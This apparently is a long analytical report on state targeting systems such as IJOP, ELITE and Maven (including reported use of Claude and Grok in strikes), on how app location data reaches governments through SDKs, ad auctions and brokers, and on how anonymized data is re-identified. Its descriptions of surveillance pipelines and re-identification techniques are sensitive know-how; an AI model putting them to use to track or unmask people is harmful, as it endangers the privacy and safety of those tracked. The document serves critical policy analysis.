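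The investigation drew on the leaked documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft first said it was unaware of any surveillance of civilians with its services. In September 2025 its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company's business records supported elements of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some services. The review did not examine the stored content, so it could not test the claims about airstrikes. The Israeli army had earlier said that Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's findings.

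### IJOP in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China with a large population of Uyghurs and other Muslims, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officers carry and had the security firm Cure53 reverse engineer it. The app prompts officers to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car color. The platform also collects data from checkpoints, cameras and devices that detect nearby phones, as well as records of electricity use and petrol station visits.

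The parts of the system that the researchers could see used simple rules. Under these rules, the police should investigate anyone who drives a car registered to someone else, uses more electricity than normal, carries a phone registered to another person or leaves their home area without permission. The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and VPNs, which hide a user's browsing from the network. Such rules can be written without examples of known offenders, but applying them requires records on the whole population, because the police can only notice unusual electricity use if they know how much everyone uses.

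IJOP produced lists of people for officers to question. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to internment camps, which they called education and training, and criminally detained another 706. A second leaked bulletin, on more than 1.8 million users of the file-sharing app Zapya, told police to investigate suspicious users individually and send those they could not clear to "concentrated training".

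Neither bulletin gave an error rate. The police were looking for people they considered untrustworthy, who could include people who had done nothing illegal. China's embassy in London dismissed the leaked documents as fabrication, but the evidence is among the best for any targeting system because the app's code and the police paperwork came to light separately and show the same practice. The police could collect the data in person, record it with their own devices, or demand it from utilities and companies, which had little power to refuse.

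### ELITE and US immigration enforcement

ELITE, a Palantir tool, has the narrower job of helping ICE find people's addresses. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that it shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. 404 Media later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, says the dossiers include a photo, a date of birth and an immigration file number. Officers can filter people by criteria such as criminal record, then draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it.

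An ICE officer testified under oath that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas before a raid in Woodburn, Oregon. An address in a health record may help the government find one person, but a cluster of such addresses can also put many other people at risk by bringing officers to the street where they live.

The government already holds the most important data. ELITE gets addresses from the health department, which, as the US digital rights group EFF points out, includes Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Medicaid has good reason to keep patients' addresses, so even a strict minimization rule would allow it. Only a limit on sharing or reuse would stop ICE from getting them.

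The address score runs from 0 to 100 and is the software's own estimate. No measured error rate is public. Measuring one would mean visiting a sample of addresses that scored, say, 90 and counting how often the person lived there. There is little doubt about the tool's existence or purpose, because the Department of Homeland Security acknowledges it in its inventory of AI systems and the reporting rests on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony. Less is known about how it is used, and the advocacy group Just Futures Law is suing ICE for records, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

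### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven Smart System, the largest current system, depends least on records about individuals. It is the US military's main software for finding and striking targets, and was also built by Palantir. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that at ten times what was possible before. Maven later supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus.

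US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. The sources include drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition software draws a box around a possible target in live video, and the user can compare available aircraft or weapons and order a strike in the same program. The system also uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder, summarizing The Washington Post and The Guardian, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

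The Pentagon has also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the attacks on Iran, according to a senior official whose statement appeared in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, describes the statement as a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief. The government filed the declaration while opposing a lawsuit that would restrict xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed them.

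No error rate for Maven is public, but there is evidence of individual failures. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to the United States and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the military needed more recent information about the building, and withholding personal records would not have prevented the attack.

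In a 2019 strike in Syria, Maven could find the target without anything from the victims' phone, bank or health records. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, in a place where the military expected enemies, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and their friend lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm workers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the case and finds no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

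CSIS views Maven more favorably and asserts that it can speed up decisions without loss of rigor. Its account draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents, which are good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence of how carefully people use it in war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target.

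### What company privacy rules could have removed

The table separates data by how the operator got it. "Bought" means purchased from data brokers or other sellers.

| System | Seized, intercepted or recorded by the operator | Held by government | Bought | What privacy rules on companies could have removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Phone data, contacts, images; probably social media links | Files on known militants | None reported | Perhaps some group and contact lists |
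| Where's Daddy? | Live phone location | Lavender's list, links between people and homes | None reported | Almost nothing |
| Gospel | Intercepted communications, satellite images | Informants' reports, earlier intelligence | None reported | Almost nothing |
| Azure call archive | Phone calls | Lists of earlier suspects | None reported | None of the calls |
| IJOP | Checkpoint, camera and phone data | Identity and residence records, officers' reports | None reported | Some utility, fuel and app records, if the state had allowed it |
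| ELITE | None reported | Health department addresses, immigration files | Possible, among its other sources | Only purchased or commercial records, if it uses them |
| Maven | Drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals | Intelligence reports | Unclear, as the full list of feeds is not public | Very little |

Privacy rules on companies might have made the most difference to Lavender and IJOP. A messaging service that does not store its users' contacts or group memberships has less data to hand over or lose to hackers. But an army can also learn who is in a group from an informant or a captured phone, and it is unclear which route Unit 8200 used. Phone companies can't cut as much data, because a network must track which tower a phone is near to be able to connect a call. Deleting old logs would not hide the phone from an army that taps the network live.

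In Xinjiang, the obstacle to data minimization is political. A Chinese utility could delete household readings after billing, but the government that wants the readings also writes the utility's rules.

Limits on the data companies collect may do nothing to restrict a targeting system that uses government records. ELITE's best-documented personal data, for example, came from a public health department. But ICE and other US agencies also buy phone location data, which comes from apps that did not have to collect it.

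## How does phone location data get from apps to governments and armies?

Phone apps pass on their users' locations through other companies' code inside the app and through the auctions that decide which advert appears on the screen. Data brokers gather the records and resell them. Software companies then load them into maps that police, immigration officers, spies and soldiers can search, usually without a warrant. The apps would work without passing this data on, so limits on companies could shrink this source more than they could shrink the intercepted calls and government files behind most known targeting systems.

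### From the app to the broker

People often let weather apps read their phone's location because the apps need to know roughly where their users are, and that permission makes the apps valuable to data collectors. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reports that Apple has made location data harder to get by requiring apps to ask before they track people. Google's changes to Android have helped much less. Collectors have responded by concentrating on apps that need location anyway, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps.

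The woman's location can leave her phone through a software development kit (SDK), a package of another company's code that the developer builds into the app. Developers add SDKs to provide a feature, study their users, show adverts or sell data. An SDK may be able to read everything the app can read. Besides the phone's coordinates, that may include nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices and the sensor that registers how she is holding the phone.

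The app can also share her location through advertising. When it has space for an advert, it starts an auction that lasts less than a second, using a system called real-time bidding. The system sends a description of the user to dozens or hundreds of companies so that advertisers can judge what the space is worth. One company wins and shows its advert, but the losers have also received the description, and no security measure stops them from keeping it. Christl and colleagues put the number of these broadcasts at a few hundred a day for an average European.

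A surveillance company can therefore get the data by joining the auctions, without buying an advert. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study from the European think tank Interface, says intelligence services could do the same through a shell company because registering as a bidder is fairly easy, but it gives no confirmed case. Retention limits on the weather app do little about this leak, because the developer can delete its own records every night but can't recall the copies that the bidders kept.

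Each record typically contains the time, the coordinates, the app, the type of phone and its language setting. Auction records may add the user's age, gender, interests and purchases. The advertising ID is the most important item because it connects the records to one another. With it, a broker can tell that a record from one address at 7:40, another from outside a hospital at 8:30 and a third from the first address at midnight all belong to one phone. The US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, says these IDs "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", since many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. The advertising industry had long called them anonymous.

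The records then go to brokers, who combine and resell them, sometimes through several intermediaries. The woman cannot know who the final buyer is, and the developer of her weather app quite possibly cannot either.

### What the buyer sees

Agencies can buy the raw records, but many prefer a search tool. The best documented tool is Webloc, which the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced in 2020. Cobwebs merged with the American company Penlink in 2023, and Penlink now sells Webloc. Christl and colleagues obtained a sales proposal that a Mexican reseller wrote for El Salvador's police in 2021 and compared it with contracts, release notes and technical specifications from other countries.

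An analyst can look up one advertising ID and follow the phone. One screenshot in the proposal shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone, some of which had sent 81 GPS positions in five days. Another shows a trip from Germany through Austria to Hungary. A heat map shows where a phone usually is by day and by night, and the proposal says an analyst can safely deduce a home and a workplace from it. The proposal also suggests sending "ground forces" to places associated with a suspect. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to find the apartment and workplace of one person and his romantic partner, according to an internal police report.

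The analyst can also start with a place instead of a suspect. Webloc lists the phones inside a boundary drawn on the map, or those that were in two or more chosen areas during a given period. In the proposal's examples, a search of a few blocks in Tel Aviv returned the routes of 103 people, and a search for phones seen in parts of both Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records. A later tool looks for links between phones based on the places they have visited. These searches resemble those the NSA's SKYNET team ran on travel between Peshawar and Lahore, but Webloc customers get the data through a subscription, whereas the NSA had to acquire the logs of Pakistan's phone companies.

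Penlink says its customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight trafficking and identify terror threats. It also says the Citizen Lab investigation describes "products that no longer exist", but doesn't name them. A Penlink brochure that appears to date from 2025 shows much the same basic functions for Webloc, and ICE has a current contract.

Local police in the United States could buy a similar but cheaper search tool, Fog Reveal, from a company called Fog Data Science. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that subscriptions cost as little as $7,500 a year, and Fog claimed to have data on 250 million devices. That is about three thousandths of a cent per device a year. Having officers follow one person around the clock for a week would probably cost more than a year's subscription.

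The sellers claim enormous coverage:

| Supplier | Source of the records | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| A broker that reached US federal agencies through defense contractors | Ad auctions | More than 1 billion devices |
| A company that reached the US military through another firm | Its SDK in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer and family safety apps | 40 million phones |
| Fog Data Science | Commercial location data from apps | 250 million devices |
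| Webloc | Apps and digital advertising | Up to 500 million devices, with three years of history |

These are sellers' figures, and they count a device whether it sends one position a month or eighty in five days. The man in Abu Dhabi was an example chosen to impress a customer, so an ordinary phone probably sends fewer positions. The advertising industry admits that a lot of its data is wrong, and a position inferred from an internet address may be accurate only to the city.

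Christl and colleagues answer that for targeted surveillance it does not matter if 90% of the data is flawed, as long as the target's device is in the set. That is right when the police already have a suspect and can check a few positions against other evidence, but much less true of target generation. A search for phones that visited a militant's house and then a border crossing will miss phones with few records and may list others that were never there, which adds to the base-rate problem.

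### Who buys it

The first firm public evidence of these purchases came in February 2020, when Byron Tau reported in The Wall Street Journal that US immigration authorities were buying location data collected through ordinary apps, such as games and weather apps. ICE had bought $190,000 of licenses in 2018, and people familiar with the work told the paper that the data had helped identify immigrants whom ICE later arrested. This is one of the few public accounts that cover the whole path from an app to an arrest.

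Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices the US border, ran its own pilot from 2019 to 2021, according to an internal privacy document cited by Interface. The agency bought data directly from a broker and used two commercial platforms, and the records came from SDKs and ad auctions. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE, the border agency and the Secret Service had broken federal law in how they bought such data. ICE has since contracted for Webloc. A document about that purchase mentions billions of location signals a day from hundreds of millions of devices. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation.

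In November 2020, Vice's technology site, Motherboard, revealed that US Special Operations Command had bought a tool called Locate X to support missions overseas. It also found that X-Mode, a company whose code was in the prayer app Muslim Pro, sold location data that reached the military through contractors. Motherboard described these as separate streams of data and did not show that Special Operations Command had the prayer app's records, though later accounts often merge the two findings. An Iowa National Guard unit that conducts drone strikes also bought location data, so purchased data has reached people who carry out attacks, though nobody has documented a strike that relied on it.

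The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, told Congress in January 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of smartphone location data. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* reports that the vendor supplied records from all over the world without marking which were American. The DIA moved the locations in the United States to a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its oversight office and senior leaders. Staff had received permission five times in two and a half years. The approval requirement covered only the American database, so it did not protect people in other countries.

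In 2023 the FBI's director told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising for a pilot project but no longer did. In March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, told a Senate hearing that the bureau does buy commercially available information and that this had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has campaigned against the practice, took this as an admission that the FBI buys Americans' location data, though Patel could also have meant other kinds of data. At the same hearing the DIA's director would not say whether his agency was still buying Americans' locations.

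In Europe the firmest case is Hungary, where at least three intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022. The Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi established this from documents and anonymous sources, and the Citizen Lab reviewed some of the documents. According to Panyi's reporting, the services also wanted to build a similar system of their own. Elsewhere the evidence is weaker:

- Austria's interior ministry has bought Tangles, the web-search platform to which Webloc is an add-on, but won't say whether it has the add-on.
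- Norway's foreign intelligence service has bought metadata from companies. The country's oversight committee concluded that this was unlawful because no statute clearly allowed it.
- Dutch services acquired datasets with tens of millions of records, mostly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. These need not contain locations.
- France's foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law that would let it buy browsing data. Parliament has not passed one.

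The Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom of information requests to European authorities. Thirty-nine British police forces would neither confirm nor deny having information about Webloc, and only five confirmed that they had none.

Interface brought together twelve oversight bodies from eleven democracies, including Canada and the United States, to find out what they know about intelligence services' purchases of commercial data. Ten of them also answered a detailed questionnaire. All but one delegation said that nobody informs them when a service signs a new contract for such data, and none has the power to delay or block one. None reported having inspected how services share bought data with partners at home or abroad. The sample is small, and bodies willing to attend a workshop are probably not the least active ones, so oversight elsewhere may be weaker.

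### How much do governments know about their own purchases?

In January 2022, outside advisers delivered a review commissioned by Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence (ODNI, 2022). They found that intelligence agencies were buying more and more commercial data, including location data, without knowing how much they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it. They also warned that the data could be used to identify everyone who attended a protest. The government released a partly declassified version of the review in June 2023 after a request from the privacy group EPIC (2023).

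The government's next problem was that dealing with dozens of data brokers, with different formats and contracts, slowed its spy agencies down. The Intercept (2025) found contract documents for a single portal through which the agencies could buy and use commercial data, including location data from mobile adverts. The portal would remove much of this obstacle without anyone collecting new records, which would undo some of the protection that comes from data being spread among many brokers.

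In September 2026 the director's office published a short report on the purchases, its first. It restates the office's 2024 rules for buying such data and gives statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, some of the uses they make of it and some of what they spend. That is progress since 2022, when nobody could have produced such numbers. But *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) points out that the report covers only the intelligence community. Federal law enforcement agencies, including ICE, publish no equivalent, though they do much of the buying that can lead to an arrest.

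### What buying adds to spying

Governments can already track phones without buying data. A phone company records which towers its customers' phones use, and a court can order it to hand over the records. Purchased data is useful mainly where this is slow or doesn't work.

The clearest advantage of advertising data is that it covers people abroad. A police force or army usually can't compel a foreign phone company to hand over data, and tapping its network takes skill and time, but adverts cross borders easily. Maps in Webloc's sales documents show people in countries including Germany, Italy, Romania, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. One shows a cluster of positions outside a particular house in St. Petersburg. A small country's police can thus buy foreign location data that once took a large signals intelligence agency to collect.

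Purchased data also lets an agency that becomes interested in a person today see whom she was near in the past. Webloc's customers can look back three years. A limit on how long brokers keep data would shorten that period, except for customers who had already copied the records. Many could have done so, because Webloc reportedly lets them export the data as a spreadsheet.

In the United States, government agencies can avoid the courts by buying location data. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The DIA told Congress that it did not read this decision as requiring a warrant for data that anyone can buy. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the intelligence committee, defended that view at the March hearing. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use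 it to find a child molester or a cartel leader, just as police may search trash left at the curb. Wyden replies that the government should not be able to buy data that it would need a judge's permission to demand.

The trash comparison is weak on awareness and scale. People know they are putting out the trash, but the woman with the weather app doesn't know about the auction. A police officer also has to go to a particular house to search its trash, while the buyer gets everyone's records at once. Cotton's point about equal access is harder to dismiss, since a rule that binds only the FBI would leave the same records for sale to criminals and foreign governments, but that is also an argument for not creating the records.

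The last advantage is its low price. A police department in a small city can now afford to search a whole population, which only a few national agencies could afford before.

AI could make this data more useful by finding patterns that an analyst would not think to look for. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies' AI can likely predict people's movements and identify targets, but that the agencies use it almost entirely in secret. There is firmer evidence that agencies use data to train models. A review of Britain's surveillance law, quoted by Interface, found that intelligence services train models on public and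 sometimes commercial datasets without looking up the individuals in them, and expected them to do this more. Limits on commercial data would therefore also leave agencies with less material for building these tools, although openly published data would remain available.

### Armies as targets

Commercial location data can also expose soldiers, because they carry phones. In 2016 an American defense contractor used such data to follow special operations troops from their bases in the United States to a sensitive staging post in Syria, without needing access to any military system. He demonstrated the method to officials at Joint Special Operations Command.

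In 2024 journalists at WIRED, the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the German news site Netzpolitik showed that anyone could do something similar. They used 3.6 billion location points that a broker had collected from phones in Germany to trace the movements of people at or around 11 US military and intelligence sites. The German reporters said the broker gave them the data free, as a sample of a subscription. According to a US Justice Department memorandum cited by Interface, the journalists could build movement profiles for tens of thousands of security and military personnel, with details such as names, family circumstances and hobbies. The ad data would not have contained all of this, but a buyer can add names and family details from other sources.

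Neither case involved an enemy. But on April 14, 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had received multiple threat reports about "adversary exploitation of commercial location data to target or surveil U.S. personnel". Wyden's office released the answer in May in *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), along with a letter from 14 members of Congress of both parties, who called it the first confirmation that this was happening in an active war zone.

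Some of the coverage claimed more than Central Command's wording supports. Central Command said it had received reports, not that it had verified them. The phrase "target or surveil" would be true even if an adversary had only watched the troops. Central Command did not name an adversary, a broker or an attack, or say whether AI played any part. Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* kept the caution in its headline and noted that lawmakers had tried and failed to get more details. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) put "target and kill" in its headline, which Central Command's answer does not establish.

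The claim is still plausible. According to the lawmakers' letter, location data can show where troops gather and what their routines are, which would help someone aim missiles, drones or roadside bombs. An enemy can find a large air base from satellite photographs, so the data would probably help more with finding a small, temporary site or learning which building fills up at night. An attacker could find such a building with very simple software that counts the phones staying inside a fence after midnight, so the reports shouldn't be doubted just because they don't mention AI.

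Delays in commercial location data limit the threat it poses. Webloc updates its data every four to 24 hours, according to its sales documents, and other commercial feeds may be faster or slower. Between updates, a buyer has only older records, which can reveal a barracks or a regular patrol route but can't guide a weapon to a moving soldier. The Israeli army's tool for detecting when a man has come home needs live tracking, which is one reason an army that can tap the phone network has little need for data brokers.

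CBS News (2023) reported the advisers' warning that foreign adversaries could use the same information as American agencies. When an agency pays a data broker, it helps fund a business that can also sell to those adversaries.

The proposed defense for the troops is data minimization. The National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency have recommended for years that people disable the advertising ID. The lawmakers want the Pentagon to do so on its phones, turn off location sharing in the field and replace Google's Chrome browser with one that collects less data. Google replied that Chrome has industry-leading security and that it has long supported stronger rules against data brokers. Central Command admitted that the ID was still active on military-issued phones, though the Pentagon was testing a way to disable it. In May it gained the ability to switch off location sharing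 on the phones it manages. Neither measure covers soldiers' personal phones or those of the drivers, cooks and interpreters who enter the same bases.

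## Does removing names from data protect the people in it?

Data brokers' location records usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name. But a record of one phone's movements shows a routine that few other people share, so whoever holds it can often work out whose it is. Removing names protects people better in published totals, such as the number of passengers who boarded at each stop, and statisticians have methods that make those totals safer. Those methods can't make it safe to sell individual location records, because they hide the individual movements the buyer is paying for.

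### A home and a workplace

Suppose a weather app has sent a data broker three months of location data from one phone, without the owner's name. The phone is in the same apartment building most nights and at the same dental clinic most weekdays. Perhaps sixty people live in the building and twelve work at the clinic, but probably only one does both. A stranger could identify her by comparing the clinic's staff page with the names on the building's doorbells.

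Software can find a person's home and workplace from phone location data with a simple rule. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, treat the place where a phone appears most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as home, and the most frequent place between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. as work.

In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge used US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers in 42 states to count how many people share each pair of home and work locations. The bureau publishes artificial records that preserve the real commuting pattern, and three separate versions of these records gave nearly identical results.

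| How precisely someone knows the home and workplace | Median number of workers with the same pair | The same number for the most exposed 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Census block, often one city block | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract, roughly a ZIP code | 21 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 92 or fewer |

A broker would therefore have to blur positions by tens of kilometers to hide most commuters. The blurred data would still be suitable for studying commuting between counties, but useless for advertising a nearby café.

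### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

Facts unrelated to movement can also single people out. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate that 87% of Americans were likely to be the only person with their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. The method compares the number of people in an area with the number of possible combinations of their characteristics. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, had 54,805 registered voters, but its five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so most voters probably shared their combination with no one else.

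Most US states collected hospital records that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, and many states gave copies to researchers and companies. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which had the same three facts alongside names. In 1997 she matched the list to hospital records and found those of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

The famous 87% figure may be too high. Golle repeated the estimate with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, which is still most of the population.

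Companies that share data also defend themselves by arguing that their datasets are incomplete. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this defense with an insurer that publishes nameless records of 1,000 of its customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of its 99,000 other customers.

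The researchers showed how an attacker could calculate whether that reply is plausible. Their model learns from a sample how common each characteristic is and which ones go together. It then estimates *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen person would have exactly this record. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else has it is:

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If the chance that a random person fits a record is one in ten million and the population is seven million, the chance that only one person fits it is about 50%. When a few people fit the record, a match can still be right by luck, which raises the chance of a correct match to about 72%.

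By this method, Sweeney's identification of Weld had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also listed how many children he had (five), the chance would have been 99.8%. Fifteen such facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, though the paper's summary applies that figure to Americans in general. Commercial datasets can contain many more facts than that. The data broker Experian sold a dataset without names that had 248 facts about each of 120 million American households.

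In tests on US census data, a model that estimates the chance that a record is unique was wrong about 5% of the time when it put that chance above 95%. But the model assumes that the published sample is representative and that the facts in it are correct, which is often untrue of brokers' data.

### Four points on a map

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users in a small European country. Each record gave only the hour and the cell tower. The researchers took a sample of people, picked random points from each person's trail and checked whether any other trail contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and nobody needed more than eleven, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?* In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and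 colleagues found that the place and time of four credit card purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people.

Blurring the data helps surprisingly little. The 2013 study found that the share of unique people falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. Taken literally, this means that making the data ten times coarser cuts the share by only a fifth, and halving the share takes data about a thousand times coarser. The rule is approximate, and some blurring reduces the share more than it predicts. With times given only to within 15 hours, or places only to within 15 neighboring towers, about half of the people were still unique. Knowing more than four points can also make up for the blur. *There goes Wally* (2018), which compared people's entire daily trails, put the chance of a unique match above 90% even when positions were accurate only to 5 kilometers.

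People in a location dataset become harder to single out only slowly as it grows. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* measured uniqueness among up to a million people and extrapolated to larger populations. Uniqueness falls more slowly the larger the dataset gets, so extending the curve in a straight line gives a minimum. By that estimate, four location points would still single out at least 73% of people among 20 million.

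A publisher can also hide where and when the trails were recorded. The dataset that Mishra and colleagues attacked contains 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in Japan, with the real coordinates and dates removed. The researchers compared its busy and empty areas with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, flipping and rotating the grid in eight ways, and Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They worked out the days of the week from commuting patterns. Five days off fell outside weekends, including a Tuesday, and only one sequence of holidays between 2015 and 2024 fitted, which meant the data began on September 15, 2019. By that dating, the quietest day was the Saturday when Typhoon Hagibis struck.

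With the map restored, 68% of the people had a combination of home and workplace that nobody else in the dataset shared. Adding one more regular destination raised this to 91%. Some of these people would have shared their combination with people in Nagoya who were not in the data. The researchers chose not to name anyone.

Most of these experiments make the attack easier in one respect, because they take the known points from the same records being searched. In practice the attacker has to match two separate sources, such as a phone log and a set of social media posts. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes research that found large mismatches between such sources in where and when they recorded people. Earlier attacks made too little allowance for these mismatches, and newer ones that account for them do better.

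### Does a match still work in a bigger population?

Researchers usually test an identification method on a few hundred or a few thousand people, but a government might want to use it on a whole country. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a way to predict a method's accuracy in the larger population from its accuracy in the smaller test.

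Call everything the attacker knows about a person their profile. If three people share a profile, a guess among them is right a third of the time, so together they add one correct guess on average. The same is true of a group of any size. The share of people whom the attacker identifies correctly, written *κ*, is therefore:

*κ* = number of different profiles ÷ number of people

What matters is how often each additional person brings a new profile. The law uses a standard statistical model, the Pitman–Yor process. If the first *n* people have *K* different profiles, the next person has a new one with probability (*α* + *dK*) ÷ (*α* + *n*), where *α* and *d* are constants that depend on the data. Adding this up over the whole population gives the expected accuracy:

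*κ*(*n*) = (1 ÷ *nd*) × [Γ(1 + *α*) Γ(*n* + *d* + *α*) ÷ (Γ(*d* + *α*) Γ(*n* + *α*)) − *α*]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. In large populations with *d* above zero, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to *n*^(*d* − 1), so it falls slowly when *d* is close to 1 and quickly when *d* is small. To make *α* and *d* easier to interpret, the researchers convert them into the entropy *h*, which measures the average information in a profile, and the tail parameter *γ*, which measures how much of the population has rare profiles.

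Measuring a method's accuracy at two group sizes is enough to estimate its accuracy at others. A method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 will identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Recognizing authors by their writing style similarly works poorly beyond about a thousand people, although language models, which also use the facts a writer mentions, can match people across much larger groups. Face recognition stays far more accurate as groups grow. From a single photograph, Google's FaceNet model would correctly identify 62% of people among everyone on Earth.

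The law is reliable when the population is not much larger than the one tested. For populations ten times larger, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for fixed facts such as birth dates, 4 for sets of points such as phone calls, and 10 for machine learning methods such as face recognition. For populations a thousand times larger, it was between 23 and 33 points. The FaceNet tests went up to a million faces, so the worldwide forecast of 62% is for a population more than seven thousand times larger and could be badly off. The law is much more dependable for predicting how well a police force's city-wide system would work across a whole country.

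### Unique does not mean identified

All of these figures measure how often a record is unique or how often a match would be right. Even if a trail is unique, an attacker can't tell whose it is without a second dataset that names the person and overlaps with the first in enough accurate details. Golle and Partridge acknowledge that there may be no directory linking a particular home and workplace to a name, but they assumed the worst because nobody can know in advance what data an attacker has.

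When researchers try to name people, they succeed less often than the uniqueness figures suggest. Sweeney later tested volunteers who had posted their DNA data without names for the Personal Genome Project. Of 1,130 volunteers, 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that she named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records, and that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. Golle and Partridge describe an earlier experiment in which John Krumm used two weeks of GPS data from the cars of 172 people. He typically located their homes to within 60 meters, but an online phone directory gave him the right name for only a little over 5% of them.

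The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that Sweeney's work is important but does not discredit removing identifiers. This view is reasonable for a research dataset with a few facts per person, where the publisher can replace the birth date with a year and the ZIP code with a county.

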